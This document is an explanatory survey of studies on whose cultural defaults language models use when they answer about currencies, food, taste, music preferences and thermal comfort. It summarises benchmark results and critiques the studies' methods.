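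Models may also lack a general method for converting units. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) tested whether Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models could tell which of two quantities is larger, including pairs that mix metric and imperial units. It attributes their answers to rules of thumb tied to particular numbers and units. Such rules would help explain how a model can give the right price per kilogram but the wrong price per pound.

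As in CAPRI, reasoning helped the larger models most. When Bui and colleagues asked for an answer alone, models with at least 70 billion parameters scored 72% lower in other currencies than in dollars. When they asked for a short explanation first, that gap disappeared, but the smaller models still scored 44% lower. The models usually reasoned from the default, starting with dollars in 91% of the currency questions.

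The explanations take extra computation. At one provider's prices for Llama 3.3, explaining first made a currency question about four times as expensive and roughly tripled the cost for weights and distances. Someone who needs an answer in Eritrean nakfa has to pay this extra cost to get a good one, but someone who wants dollars doesn't. The difference would be smaller with a model that reasons before every answer, because the dollar user would pay for reasoning too. Bui and colleagues acknowledge that a dedicated conversion tool would work better, but expect people to ask a chatbot anyway because the question seems simple.

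## Which foods does a model treat as ordinary?

If someone in Singapore asks a chatbot for an ordinary breakfast and it suggests cereal with milk, the model could lack information about Singaporean breakfasts, or it could have that information but default to another country's. Adding "in Singapore" to the question would fix only the second problem.

Researchers have tested what models know about food much more than which foods they treat as ordinary. Most of their questions name a dish or a country, so a wrong answer usually means the model lacks the knowledge or can't retrieve it. The questions cover what people eat and what dishes contain, not how the food tastes.

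### What goes into a dish

*Does Mapo Tofu Contain Coffee?* (Zhou, Karidi and colleagues, 2024) introduces FmLAMA, a test built from Wikidata, a public database that lists the ingredients and countries of origin of thousands of dishes. The test turns each dish into a sentence with a gap, such as "Mapo tofu is a dish made with ___", and the model gives a probability to every ingredient on a long list. Native speakers wrote five versions of the sentence in each of six languages: English, Chinese, Arabic, Korean, Russian and Hebrew.

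The main score is higher when a model ranks the right ingredients near the top. Suppose Wikidata lists two ingredients for a dish, and the model ranks them first and fourth. The share of correct guesses is 100% at rank one (1 of 1) and 50% at rank four (2 of 4), so the dish scores the average, 75%.

The researchers tested eight models in English on 1,549 dishes from 14 countries. The models ranged from BERT (2018) to Llama 3, which did best. The table compares Llama 3 with a program that always guesses the same ten common ingredients. The last column reports how three people who knew each cuisine judged Llama 3's top guesses. They also accepted reasonable substitutes and traditional ingredients that Wikidata leaves out.

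| Origin of the dishes | Same ten guesses | Llama 3 | Llama 3, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11% | 37% | 70% |
| United Kingdom | 19% | 32% | 72% |
| India | 12% | 38% | 64% |
| China | 9% | 30% | 69% |
| Italy | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Iran | 13% | 46% | 52% |
| Russia | 11% | 12% | 45% |

Zhou and colleagues report a pronounced bias towards American food. American dishes score well on every measure, and common ingredients can't explain this, because the trivial program does badly on American dishes. But the United States isn't clearly first. Averaged over the eight models, India is slightly ahead on the main score, and the human judges put Britain ahead for Llama 3. Iran's 46% comes from only 21 dishes, and the judges were much less impressed. Llama 3's result on Russian dishes, at the bottom of the table, is more striking, because it did barely better than a program that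 has no information about them.

Since a dish's name largely reveals its country, these errors mostly come from missing knowledge. Llama 3 often seemed to recognise the country but not the dish. Pasta made up 47% of its wrong guesses for Italian dishes, butter 45% for French ones and tofu 40% for Japanese ones. Adding the country to the sentence ("In Italy, …") raised scores, which could mean that the models knew more about some dishes than they had shown, or just that they guessed pasta more often and were right more often.

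Llama 3 did best with English prompts for dishes from every country, including China. Scores fell when the researchers put a dish's foreign name into an English sentence, but they stayed higher than when the whole sentence was in the foreign language. A Chinese speaker asking this model about mapo tofu would therefore do better to ask in English, even if she typed the dish's name in Chinese.

The language of a prompt can also change which foods a model names. In *MAKIEval* (2025), the foods ChatGPT named for the same countries agreed closely between pairs of European languages, and between Japanese and Korean, but agreement between other pairs of languages varied widely.

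### What people eat on an ordinary day

Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *BLEnD*, asked about habits that, unlike ingredients, rarely appear in encyclopedias, with questions such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?" They wrote 500 such questions, 105 of them about food, and put a country's name into each. Five or more people from each of 16 countries and regions answered, and a model's answer counts as right if it matches any of theirs.

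The International AI Safety Report 2026 cites a test in which 16 models correctly answered, on average, 79% of the questions about the United States in English and 12% of those about Ethiopia in Amharic. Both figures cover all six topics in the test, from sport to family life, although food was one of the harder ones. The 12% reflects both the models' limited knowledge of Ethiopia and their poor Amharic. Every question names the country, so the scores reveal almost nothing about which country a model assumes by default.

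Newer models do better. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) extended BLEnD to 33 language-place pairs and tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. The table shows some of GPT-4.1's scores on the short-answer questions.

| Place | Local language | English |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Malay: 77% | 85% |
| United States | – | 80% |
| France | French: 79% | 67% |
| China | Chinese: 74% | 69% |
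| Algeria | Arabic: 59% | 61% |
| Ireland | Irish: 41% | 60% |
| Sri Lanka | Tamil: 39% | 47% |
| Morocco | Arabic: 31% | 43% |
| Ethiopia | Amharic: 35% | 42% |

GPT-4.1's gap between the United States and Ethiopia in Amharic is 45 points here, down from 67 for the average model of 2024. That drop overstates the progress, because GPT-4.1 is stronger than the average 2024 model. Asking in English narrows the gap by only 7 points, so most of the rest is probably due to missing knowledge of Ethiopia.

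The scores in the table don't split cleanly between Western and non-Western countries. GPT-4.1 did about as well on Algeria as on Ireland, and better on Singapore than on the United States. Small differences mean little, because more answers count as right for countries whose annotators disagreed more. Still, if GPT-4.1 suggested cereal to someone in Singapore, a lack of information about Singapore probably wouldn't be the reason.

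Some scores are too high to trust. One team's system, built on a GPT-5.2 model with a searchable collection of cultural facts, scored 98% on the questions about Ethiopia, which had been public with their answers since 2024. On the questions about Morocco, which were new to the test, the same system scored 32% in Arabic and 48% in English. Ousidhoum and colleagues think it plausible that developers had trained some of the newest models on the public answers.

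GPT-4.1 also scored far higher when it could choose from four options, with 77% for Ethiopia and 85% for Morocco. The wrong options are answers from other countries, so the model can often pick out the Moroccan habit from a list even when it can't name it unprompted. The multiple-choice scores are slightly inflated by comparison, because that version leaves out questions for which a country's annotators had no typical answer. Someone who asks for a breakfast idea doesn't supply four options, so the short-answer score is a better guide to what she will get.

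GPT-4's wrong answers help show what it substitutes when it lacks local knowledge. Myung and colleagues had people check a sample of these errors, and the reviewers classed 48% of those about Ethiopia as stereotypical. For West Java, the model often answered "seblak", one of the region's best-known dishes, regardless of the question about food. Its answers about North Korea mostly described South Korea.

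In these errors, GPT-4 identified the right region but lacked the detail, and defaulted to a famous dish or one from a neighboring area. Reporting bias would produce this kind of mistake, in which a famous dish replaces the ordinary one.

### Real dishes that models call fictional

*You are what you eat?* (Magomere, Ishida and colleagues, 2024) starts from dishes instead of BLEnD's questions, which make sense everywhere. Its dataset, World Wide Dishes, holds 765 dishes that volunteers submitted from their own lives, with names in 131 languages. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 3 each dish's local name and asked which country the dish came from.

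GPT-3.5 was right for 61% of the African dishes and at least 91% of those from every other continent. The larger Llama 3 model was right for 50% of the African dishes and at least 79% of those from elsewhere. Sometimes a model answered that a dish was fictional, most often with African dishes but also with some from North America. Calling a real dish fictional is a worse error than naming the wrong country, because it presents a gap in the model's knowledge as proof that the dish doesn't exist.

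The other tasks gave the model the dish's country as well as its name, and asked about ingredients, utensils and mealtimes. For these tasks, the score is the number of items that appear on both the model's list and the volunteer's, divided by the number of different items on the two lists combined. If the model answers "fork, spoon" and the volunteer wrote "spoon, hands", they share one item out of three, so the score is 0.33. On utensils, GPT-3.5 scored 0.47 for African dishes and 0.80 for European ones. On ingredients, it scored 0.34 for African dishes and 0.32 for European ones, so African dishes no longer scored lower.

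The gap in naming countries may partly reflect how the collection grew. It has 512 African dishes and 39 from North America. The shorter list may contain mostly well-known dishes, while the longer one is likely to include many that even neighbours wouldn't recognise. Models may well know less about African food, but a fair comparison would need dishes that are equally familiar where they come from.

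Magomere and colleagues also asked three image generators for photographs of named dishes from named countries. In a small pilot study, people from five African countries and the United States reviewed the results. DALL-E 2 often showed the wrong dish, DALL-E 3 tended to produce cartoonish pictures with exaggerated cultural stereotypes, and Stable Diffusion 2.1 often produced images that barely looked like food. The generators depicted American dishes better than African ones, but still not well.

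Each prompt named both the dish and the country, so these are failures of knowledge too. DALL-E 3's pictures resemble the seblak answers in using national stereotypes in place of details the model lacks.

The researchers then used CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a phrase, to compare the images with flattering descriptions such as "fine dining" and unflattering ones such as "cheap" and "greasy". For all three generators, images of both African and North American food were closer to the unflattering descriptions, which doesn't fit a simple preference for Western cooking. CLIP learned its associations from captioned images on the web, so the result may reflect those associations as much as the pictures themselves.

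### How cuisines relate to each other

Knowing a cuisine includes knowing which others it resembles. Singapore and Malaysia share many dishes, so someone who knows one country's breakfasts can make good guesses about the other's. *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), an article from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, describes a study that tested whether models capture such similarities.

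The researchers asked eight open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, the same questions about 170 countries. For each country, they recorded the probability each model gave to every possible answer. They then compared the countries to calculate how many distinct patterns of answers there were and how much the countries had in common. Currency has many patterns and little overlap, while food should also have many patterns but a lot of overlap, because staples and cooking styles cross borders.

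None of the models correctly judged how much countries share food. They generally treated it like currency, as if each country had a cuisine that no other country shared. The exception seems to be GPT-2, a small model from 2019, which treated all countries as alike on every subject. Size didn't help. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model did better overall than the 70-billion-parameter one.

The comparison with people is less damning than it sounds, because the eighty people who ranked the subjects by how much they expected answers to vary between countries also put national dishes near currency. The criticism depends on the claim that cuisines overlap in ways that currencies don't. That is surely true of everyday food, but answers to a question about national dishes tend to set countries apart.

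Carichon, Rampa and Farnadi (2026), in *Can LLMs Cook Jamaican Couscous?*, found a similar weakness in recipes. They asked eight open models to adapt dishes to other countries and compared the results with adaptations by human cooks. People changed a recipe more when the two countries were culturally further apart, but the models' changes mostly didn't follow that pattern. In one example, a human version of Jamaican couscous combined Moroccan and Jamaican ingredients, while a model's version used mostly Jamaican ones and kept little of the couscous recipe. The model's version drew on some knowledge of Jamaican food but didn't reflect how a Jamaican cook would treat a Moroccan dish.

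Recent commercial models also have trouble telling which regional cuisine a dish belongs to, at least from photographs. *CulturalMenuBench* (Zeng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 587 dishes from a Chinese recipe site. Most of the tasks involve matching, such as pairing a photograph of a dish with its cooking steps. With four options to choose from, GPT-5 got 97% right and Claude Opus 4.6 got 96%. But when asked which of four Chinese regional cuisines a dish belonged to, eight models scored only 38 to 56%, with GPT-5.1 falling from 97% to 49%.

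The models did well when a cuisine has an obvious look. They were right 78% of the time on Sichuan dishes, with their red chilli oil, but only 19% of the time on Anhui dishes, where guessing would give 25%. Their mistakes also didn't follow the similarities between cuisines. A model that could partly tell related cuisines apart from others should confuse Cantonese food with Hakka food more often than with north-eastern food, but only 10 to 22% of the errors stayed within a group of related cuisines, compared with 18% for random guessing.

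The models evidently did know where many of these dishes come from but couldn't connect the photographs to that knowledge. When Zeng and colleagues gave three of the models only the dishes' names, the models scored 67 to 70%, 7 to 18 points more than with the photographs. Giving the name and the photograph together also helped. This failure differs from a wrong default because telling the model where the user lives wouldn't help.

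Zeng and colleagues describe the whole difference as a gap between having knowledge and applying it, but some of it arises because the regional questions are harder. People got only 69% of them right by majority vote, so a photograph often doesn't give enough information to answer. The best models scored 13 points below people, a much smaller gap than the 40-point drop from the matching tasks to the regional questions.

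The dishes from outside China come from the same site, which makes them a strange test of knowledge about other countries. An "Italian" recipe there is Italian food as people in China cook it, so a model could lose points for knowing how Italians make it. The researchers had to remove an item called "Mexican bread", a Chinese bakery product that the site had filed under Mexican cuisine.

### Pizza, sushi and biryani

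Asking about a favourite food is a better test of defaults because the question names no country. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, all of whom had lived in one country their whole lives. Each wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Some, chosen at random, wrote alone, while the others used GPT-4o, which suggested up to ten words to continue the sentence whenever they paused.

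GPT-4o's first food suggestion was always pizza or sushi, and its first festival suggestion was always Christmas. Once the text gave some Indian context, the suggestions became Indian. Since GPT-4o could make Indian suggestions, the problem was its default rather than a lack of knowledge. In a trial before the experiment, the researchers told the model to "give American suggestions". It behaved much as it did without the instruction, defaulting to Western suggestions and switching to Indian ones when the text mentioned something Indian.

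"Western" doesn't quite describe a default that includes sushi. Sushi is popular in America, but its inclusion also fits a finding from CROQ, whose open questions include some about food. When told to pick a country, models often pick Japan.

The suggestions made Indian and American texts more alike. The researchers measured similarity with embeddings, which turn texts into lists of numbers that are similar when the texts have similar content and wording. The average similarity between an Indian and an American text on the same topic rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them (the maximum is 1), an increase of 0.44 standard deviations, which is a small to medium effect.

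Some of this would happen with any shared assistant. Suggestions made up about half of the Indian participants' text and 42% of the Americans', and texts within each country also became more alike. Suggestions moved Indian texts 0.22 standard deviations closer to what Americans wrote without suggestions, and American texts 0.12 closer to what Indian participants wrote without them. Both shifts are small, and the Indian one may be larger partly because the Indian participants accepted more suggestions.

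The suggestions also reduced a simple classifier's accuracy at identifying who had written what, from 91% to 84% across all four topics and from 83% to 60% for the emails alone. The emails mention no food or festivals, so the suggestions affected style as well as subject matter.

With suggestions, the Indians finished in 35% less time and the Americans in 30% less, a difference that could easily be chance. But the Indians gained less speed from each suggestion they accepted, and they edited suggestions in slightly more of their texts (64% versus 59%). A default that doesn't fit seems to make some extra work for the user, even when she ends up with the text she wanted.

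There is much less evidence that the suggestions changed which foods people chose. None of the 24 Indians who wrote alone named sushi as their favourite food, while 3 of the 36 with suggestions did. If the suggestions had no effect, all three would still be in the larger group by chance about one time in five. The share choosing Christmas rose only from 3 of 24 to 5 of 36. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers are too small for firm conclusions. Most participants ignored the first suggestion and wrote about what they liked.

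Participants' descriptions of food changed when they wrote with GPT-4o. One Indian participant who wrote alone described a Malabar-style chicken biryani, with nutmeg in the recipe and raita, lemon pickle and date chutney on the side. Another, who wrote with GPT-4o, loved biryani for its "rich flavors and spices" and its aromatic rice. The researchers see a Western gaze in words like "rich" and "aromatic", which present a familiar dish as exotic.

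That interpretation is plausible but hard to confirm from this experiment. The researchers looked closely only at the Indian texts, so they can't say whether an American's account of her mother's meatloaf became just as bland. A model that suggests the most likely next words will tend to produce stock phrases about any food. But many of the English stock phrases about biryani probably come from restaurant menus and reviews for people who don't eat it every week, so a person who accepts them may describe her own dish in words meant for someone else.

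## Can a model predict how food tastes, and to whom?

A model can learn from recipes what goes into a biryani. Predicting how it tastes is harder, because the model has to connect the ingredients with what people report when they eat the dish, and those people may disagree. Researchers have tested such predictions against the judgements of human tasters. In the largest tests, all the tasters lived in the United States, so we know more about how well models predict the judgements of people there than of people elsewhere.

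### What text can teach about sensation

Text contains a surprising amount of information about the senses. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues ran an early test of this in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023). They asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the similarity of two sensations on a scale from 0 to 1. The test covered colour, taste and four aspects of hearing: pitch, loudness, consonants and timbre (the quality that distinguishes a violin from a flute). The models received written descriptions, such as a colour's code, and three examples of human ratings.

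The best model's ratings correlated with people's at .92 for pitch, .89 for loudness and colour, .57 for consonants, .54 for taste and .42 for timbre. GPT-4 was trained partly on images, but it improved on the older models about as much for taste as for colour, so richer text probably explains the improvement better than the images do.

The human data on taste came from an older experiment with ten simple tastes, including salt, sugar, acid, bitter quinine and mixtures such as sugar with quinine. The researchers calculated similarity from how often people mistook one taste for another:

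similarity of x and y = √[(x called y × y called x) / (x called x × y called y)]

Each term is a proportion of answers. If people confused salt and a salt substitute 30% of the time in each direction, and got each one right 60% of the time, the similarity would be 0.3 / 0.6, or 0.5.

A correlation of .54 means that GPT-3.5's ratings account for about 29% of the variation in these similarities. That is hard to interpret because there is no figure for how well two groups of people would agree about taste. For consonants, GPT-4's correlation was only .57, but that is higher than the agreement between two groups of people (.46). The taste data were also already in print, so the models could have learned from them directly.

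A second experiment is more relevant to whose experience a model describes. Russian has separate basic words for darker blue (*siniy*) and lighter blue (*goluboy*). Marjieh and colleagues showed 330 colours to 103 English speakers in the UK and 51 Russian speakers, who named each from a list of 15 words. GPT-4 did the same task in both languages, using the colours' codes. In Russian, it mostly chose *siniy* for 18 colours and *goluboy* for 33, while Russian speakers mostly chose *siniy* for 29 and *goluboy* for 26. GPT-4 therefore distinguished the two blues, but put the boundary between them in a different place. In English, it overused turquoise, usually choosing it for 46 colours, compared with 15 for English speakers.

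A model can learn how two populations divide the same sensations and use the language of the question to choose between them. This works for blue because Russian has separate words for light and dark blue. It would help less with an English question about whether a curry is hot, since people in Leeds and Singapore use the same word for different amounts of chilli.

### Saline and wheat

Words also have associations that depend on how people use the things they name. Researchers measure these with perceptual strength ratings, which score from 0 to 5 how strongly a word brings a particular sense to mind. Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings*, had four OpenAI models rate 3,611 English words using the instructions given to human raters.

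For taste, GPT-4 and GPT-4o had a correlation of about .47 with people's average ratings, the same as the correlation between two groups of ten people. Two things weaken this as evidence of human-level performance. Most of the words have little to do with food, and people's average taste rating was only 0.38, so much of the comparison concerns small differences between words that nobody associates with taste. The models also had an easier target, because the average of all the raters is less noisy than the average of ten. A perfect predictor could have reached roughly .8, by a standard formula for combining noisy ratings.

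GPT-4 and GPT-4o rated "saline" highly for taste, presumably because saline is salt water, but people gave it a low rating, probably because they know it from hospitals. People rated the taste of "wheat" highly, apparently thinking of bread and other foods made from it, while the models gave it a low rating that would suit the raw grain. Lee and colleagues conclude that people judge such words by experience and usage, while models judge them by definitions.

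That explanation fits these two words but not all the others. The models also gave "vineyard" a higher taste rating than people did, and when asked why, GPT-4o or GPT-4 mentioned grapes and wine. A vineyard is a piece of land, so here the model's association was looser than people's. Among the words where the models and people differed most on taste, the models rated 31 higher than people did and only four lower.

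If people do rate words by habit, ratings should vary with what people eat. "Wheat" might suggest toast to someone in Leeds and noodles to someone in Singapore, and bring little flavour to mind for someone who mostly eats rice. Lee and colleagues used only English ratings, but researchers have collected similar ones in Russian, Dutch, Italian, French, Mandarin and Korean, and could use them to test whether models reproduce such differences.

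### Which burger tastes more like beef?

*TASTEBENCH* (Thomas, Patnaik and colleagues, 2026) tests models against ratings from people who had eaten the food. The non-profit NECTAR supplied more than 21,000 evaluations of 215 products, of which 121 were plant-based meats, such as burgers and bacon, and 94 were dairy-free products, such as milk and cheddar. Untrained tasters rated how closely each product resembled the animal product it imitates, so the test does not measure whether they enjoyed the food.

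The models were given the ingredients and photographs of two products from the same category, and predicted which one omnivores would find more like the original in a blind tasting. An answer is right if it matches the order of the tasters' average ratings. There are 935 pairs.

| Who or what ordered the products | Agreement with the panel's average |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 63.0% |
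| Median taster | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.4% |
| Gemini combined with a small model trained on the ratings | 68.3% |
| Approximate ceiling | 82.5% |

The ceiling comes from splitting the panel in half and measuring how well the two halves' rankings agree. Even a perfect model would be unlikely to do much better, because the panel's average is slightly noisy.

Individual tasters agreed far less. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance, was .077. Two tasters put a pair of products in the same order 54.7% of the time.

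People who barely agree with each other can still produce a stable average. Suppose 65% of tasters find burger A more like beef and 35% choose burger B. Two tasters chosen at random will agree about 54.5% of the time (0.65² + 0.35²), which is very close to the real figure, but a panel of 100 will almost always favour A.

So even within one American panel, people disagree about how a product tastes. In this example, a model that always gave the panel's answer would be wrong for 35% of the tasters. Some of them might answer differently if they tried the burgers again, and Thomas and colleagues can't separate such inconsistency from lasting differences in taste. Either way, a confident "this one tastes more like beef" describes an average and will be wrong for many readers.

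Gemini scored about the same as the median taster, but the tasters were reporting what they tasted, not trying to guess the panel's average. Gemini's 65.4% was also its best result from seven combinations of inputs. Adding nutrition facts to the ingredients and photographs lowered the score to 62.5%, and a second run with the best combination scored 63.9%. About 29% of Gemini's answers changed between runs, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. The combined model's lead also shrinks when it is tested only on pairs that the tasters had rated themselves, where its score falls from 68.3% to 66.1%.

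Still, Gemini seems to predict something about taste rather than only recalling reviews. It identified a specific product in 12.5% of pairs but was not significantly more accurate on those pairs. Telling it to reason only from composition and appearance lowered its accuracy by half a percentage point.

Knowing how individual molecules taste didn't improve predictions about the food much. Thomas and colleagues tested three programs that classify molecules as sweet, bitter, sour, umami or undefined. The programs were right 84% to 90% of the time, but switching between them made no clear difference to the predictions. A burger's flavour and texture depend on how its ingredients combine, which the molecule labels don't capture.

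All the TasteBench judgements came from a screened sample of consumers in two American cities, and nobody has tested whether the results hold elsewhere. The choice of products may also matter. They include breakfast sausages, deli turkey and coffee creamer, and someone in Singapore who rarely eats these may have a different idea of how the originals should taste. A model could improve its TasteBench score by learning what Americans expect a breakfast sausage to taste like, without getting better at predicting how it would taste to that person.

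People also disagree about food they have only seen in photographs. In *FoodSense* (Ishraq, Aarushi and colleagues, 2026), 8,382 people rated how good the food in 2,987 pictures was likely to taste. On a scale where 1 is perfect consistency, single ratings had a reliability of .169, while the average of about 21 ratings reached .813. The pictures came from Yelp pages for American restaurants. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully remove cultural bias, because the raters are used to the foods shown, but they consider the United States diverse enough for their purpose. They didn't record the raters' demographics, so nobody can check whether people from different backgrounds expected different tastes. A model trained on the averages would learn one expected taste for each picture, without learning who expected it.

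### Whose taste the prompt asks for

The TasteBench prompt asks about "omnivores" without naming a country. An earlier study, also led by Anna Thomas, included the country in its prompt. *What Can Large Language Models Do for Sustainable Food?* (Thomas, Yee and colleagues, 2025) aimed to redesign a restaurant menu so that diners' choices would cause lower greenhouse gas emissions without leaving the diners less satisfied.

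The original menu had 36 dishes based on popular orders from British delivery apps. A model invented 20 vegetarian or vegan dishes, then rated all 56 from 1 to 10 according to "standard American omnivore taste preferences". A separate program chose 36 dishes, favouring those with high ratings while limiting emissions and harm to animals. It also used the ratings to estimate how often people would order each dish.

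The researchers then asked 552 people in the United States to choose from different versions of the menu. The dishes people chose from the version based on OpenAI's o1-preview had 79% lower emissions than those chosen from the original menu, and satisfaction was practically unchanged. The participants didn't eat the food, so this measures how appealing the descriptions were, not how the food tasted.

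Naming the population was sensible here because the diners were American and mostly ate meat, and it avoided an unstated assumption about whose tastes were being predicted. But the program that chose the dishes received only numbers, and the finished menu doesn't show whose preferences shaped it. If a canteen in Singapore reused the ratings, it would be choosing food for imagined Americans, and its diners would have no way of knowing.

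The researchers didn't repeat the ratings with another country in the prompt, so it is unclear how much difference the word "American" made. The ratings also weren't very accurate for Americans. When people ordered one dish more often than another, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had rated the more popular dish higher 73% of the time, and o1-preview only 56%. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Thomas and colleagues also asked models which of two recipes "people" would prefer, without saying which people. The recipes had similar ingredients but clearly different average ratings from Food.com users. GPT-4o did best, with 64% right. When one recipe was vegetarian and the other wasn't, the models did worse if users had preferred the vegetarian one. The paper calls this an omnivore bias. It resembles false generality, since the models' predictions of what "people" like favoured meat more than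 the ratings did.

The models also did poorly at predicting the results of real tastings. On 495 comparisons of plant-based meats by American omnivores in Chicago, the best model, o1-preview, scored 64%, while a set of simple rules based on nutrition labels scored 67%. The rule for predicting which product people liked more overall was to pick the one with more fat and salt. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 64% for o1-preview. These scores aren't comparable with TasteBench's, because this test included only pairs with a statistically significant difference between the products. But they show that even fairly clear American preferences were hard for 2024 models to predict.

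### Simulated people who like too much

Some companies now offer panels of simulated consumers, in which a model answers survey questions as if it were many different people. If this worked for food, a researcher could find out how a dish tastes to a 60-year-old in Singapore without recruiting one. The most detailed evidence comes from a study of taste in music.

In *Tastes without distinction*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with 9,249 people who were asked in a 2012 American survey which of 17 kinds of music they liked. For each person, they wrote a persona prompt, an instruction to answer as someone who fits a given description. The description included the person's age, sex, race, ethnicity, education, income and whether they lived in a city. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 then answered the same questions, producing 554,940 simulated responses.

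| Share who like it | Real people | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folk | 19% | 82% | 45% | 61% |
| Gospel | 26% | 86% | 76% | 89% |
| Classic rock | 51% | 96% | 99% | 95% |
| Hip-hop | 19% | 18% | 24% | 19% |
| Reggae | 16% | 7% | 11% | 14% |
| Average of all 17 | 24% | 46% | 40% | 46% |

The simulated people liked far more than real people do, especially music that rarely reaches the charts. The models' estimates were close for hip-hop and too low for reggae, so a tendency to answer yes to everything does not fully explain the errors.

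Ma and colleagues compared the list of music each real person liked with the lists from their simulated counterparts. Overall, the errors were slightly larger for white, richer and better-educated people, although those groups probably wrote more of the training text and so one might expect the models to simulate them best. All the personal details together explained only 6% of the variation in error, so WEIRD bias does not explain the models' mistakes well.

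The overall result combines two opposite patterns, though, because the models simulated white people better than others on popular music and worse on other music. Stereotypes may explain the worse results. In the survey, white people were about 10 percentage points more likely than others to like folk, after allowing for their other characteristics. Among the simulated people, the gap was about 48 points. If the models made white personas like folk when most white people don't, they would make larger errors for white people on such music.

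More importantly, the study only compares groups within one WEIRD country, the United States, so it can't show whether the models would simulate Singaporeans or Ethiopians worse than Americans. A model could favour American taste in general without predicting rich Americans' tastes any better than poor Americans'.

The models exaggerated other group differences too. Real women were 11 points more likely than men to like Broadway musicals, while simulated women were about 56 points more likely. For pop music, the models reversed the difference between white people and others. They also misrepresented which tastes go together. In the survey, liking hip-hop had almost no connection with liking bluegrass (.07 on a scale from 0 to 1), but in the simulated responses the connection was strong (.61).

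Ma and colleagues suggest two causes, neither of which they tested. Post-training rewards agreeable answers, which could make simulated people say they like things. People also write a lot about what music means, such as opera being for the elite, but much less about what ordinary listeners enjoy. This second cause is a form of reporting bias, and it could easily affect answers about food. People often write that the British like bland food and that Indians like it spicy, while the many who don't fit these stereotypes have less reason to say so. A simulated panel could then overstate how many people would like a new curry sauce and how closely their opinions follow nationality.

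## Whose idea of warm, cold and comfortable does a model use?

Temperature should be easier to test than taste because researchers already have more than 100,000 thermal comfort votes from people in real buildings, along with the room conditions at the time. They could give a model the same conditions and compare its answer with the person's vote. Only one study seems to have done this, and all its participants came from one country.

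### Voting on someone else's behalf

In *TCEval*, Li (2025) asked four open models to play characters with traits such as sex, age, height and weight. Each model was also told the person's clothing, activity and room conditions, and used the PMV scale to rate how warm the person would feel. Li compared these ratings with the votes of the real people the characters were based on, which came from a Chinese collection of field measurements.

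| Model | Exact match | Within one point |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 31% | 57% |
| Qwen3 32B | 28% | 51% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26% | 43% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 20% | 38% |

DeepSeek-R1's rate of exact matches was in the same range as that of PMV, the formula that engineers use, although the two figures come from different data. *Replication of Thermal Comfort Cohort Models* (2026) reports that PMV predicts only 33% of individual votes correctly in the second ASHRAE database.

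The second column is less impressive. A program that picked one of the seven points at random would land within one point of a person's vote 43% of the time, or 29% if the vote was at either end of the scale, so Gemma and Mistral did little or no better than chance on this measure. Li takes this column as a sign that models often get the direction of a person's comfort right, but a model that answers "neutral" for someone who feels slightly warm counts as within one point even though it has missed the direction.

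Li also tested whether the models could tell the categories apart. If one person voted "cool" and another didn't, a useful model should usually give "cool" a higher probability for the first person. Li's measure, the area under the curve, is the share of such pairs that the model gets right. For most categories it was near 0.5, about what random guessing would give.

The models often answered "neutral" and failed to reproduce strong sensations such as cold and hot. But even a program that always answered "neutral" would be within one point of everyone who voted slightly cool, neutral or slightly warm, which is usually most people in an ordinary building. So either the Chinese sample had an unusual number of people who were very hot or very cold, or the models made many other errors too.

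Mistral matched people's votes worst, yet Li found it surprisingly good at matching the PMV formula's values for the same rooms. This is only one model, so the result could be chance, but it suggests that a model can learn the textbook formula for comfort without learning how people vote. That formula is based mostly on young Americans and Danes in climate chambers.

### Telling a cultural default from a cautious one

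These results can't show whose idea of comfort the models used. A model might call a Chinese office neutral because "neutral" is a safe answer, or because its answer reflects a population that would feel neutral there. Either would produce the same cluster of answers in the middle of the scale. Li's examples of traits also don't include where the person lives. If the prompts left that out, they were underspecified, and even a model with extensive information about Chinese winters had no cue to use it.

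An invented example shows what a better test would need. Suppose people in Leeds feel neutral at 22 °C and people in Singapore at 26 °C, and everyone's vote rises by one point for every 4 °C increase. The table compares the two groups' average votes with those of three imaginary models.

| | Leeds, 20 °C | Leeds, 30 °C | Singapore, 20 °C | Singapore, 30 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.5 | +2 | −1.5 | +1 |
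| Cautious model (halves every vote) | −0.25 | +1 | −0.75 | +0.5 |
| British model (votes as if everyone lived in Leeds) | −0.5 | +2 | −0.5 | +2 |
| Warm model (adds a point to every vote) | +0.5 | +3 | −0.5 | +2 |

In Singapore, the cautious model rates the cool room too warm and the warm room too cool, while the British model rates both rooms one point too warm. A researcher with only Singaporean votes could therefore tell these two models apart by the direction of their errors, which a match rate doesn't show. But the warm model gives the same answers for Singapore as the British model, so the researcher would also need the votes from Leeds to tell which of those two has a cultural default and which exaggerates warmth for everybody.

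A real test would keep the room, clothing, activity, age and sex the same, change only where the person lives, and compare the model's answers with votes from people in each place under those conditions. Much of the human data already exists. Li names the ASHRAE database as a source for TCEval, but has so far run the comparison only on the Chinese data. The test should vary more than temperature, because *From Heat Stress to Perception* (2026) finds that the conditions that influence people's votes differ systematically between climates. It would also have to account for translation, since an Indonesian who votes "cool" may be comfortable.

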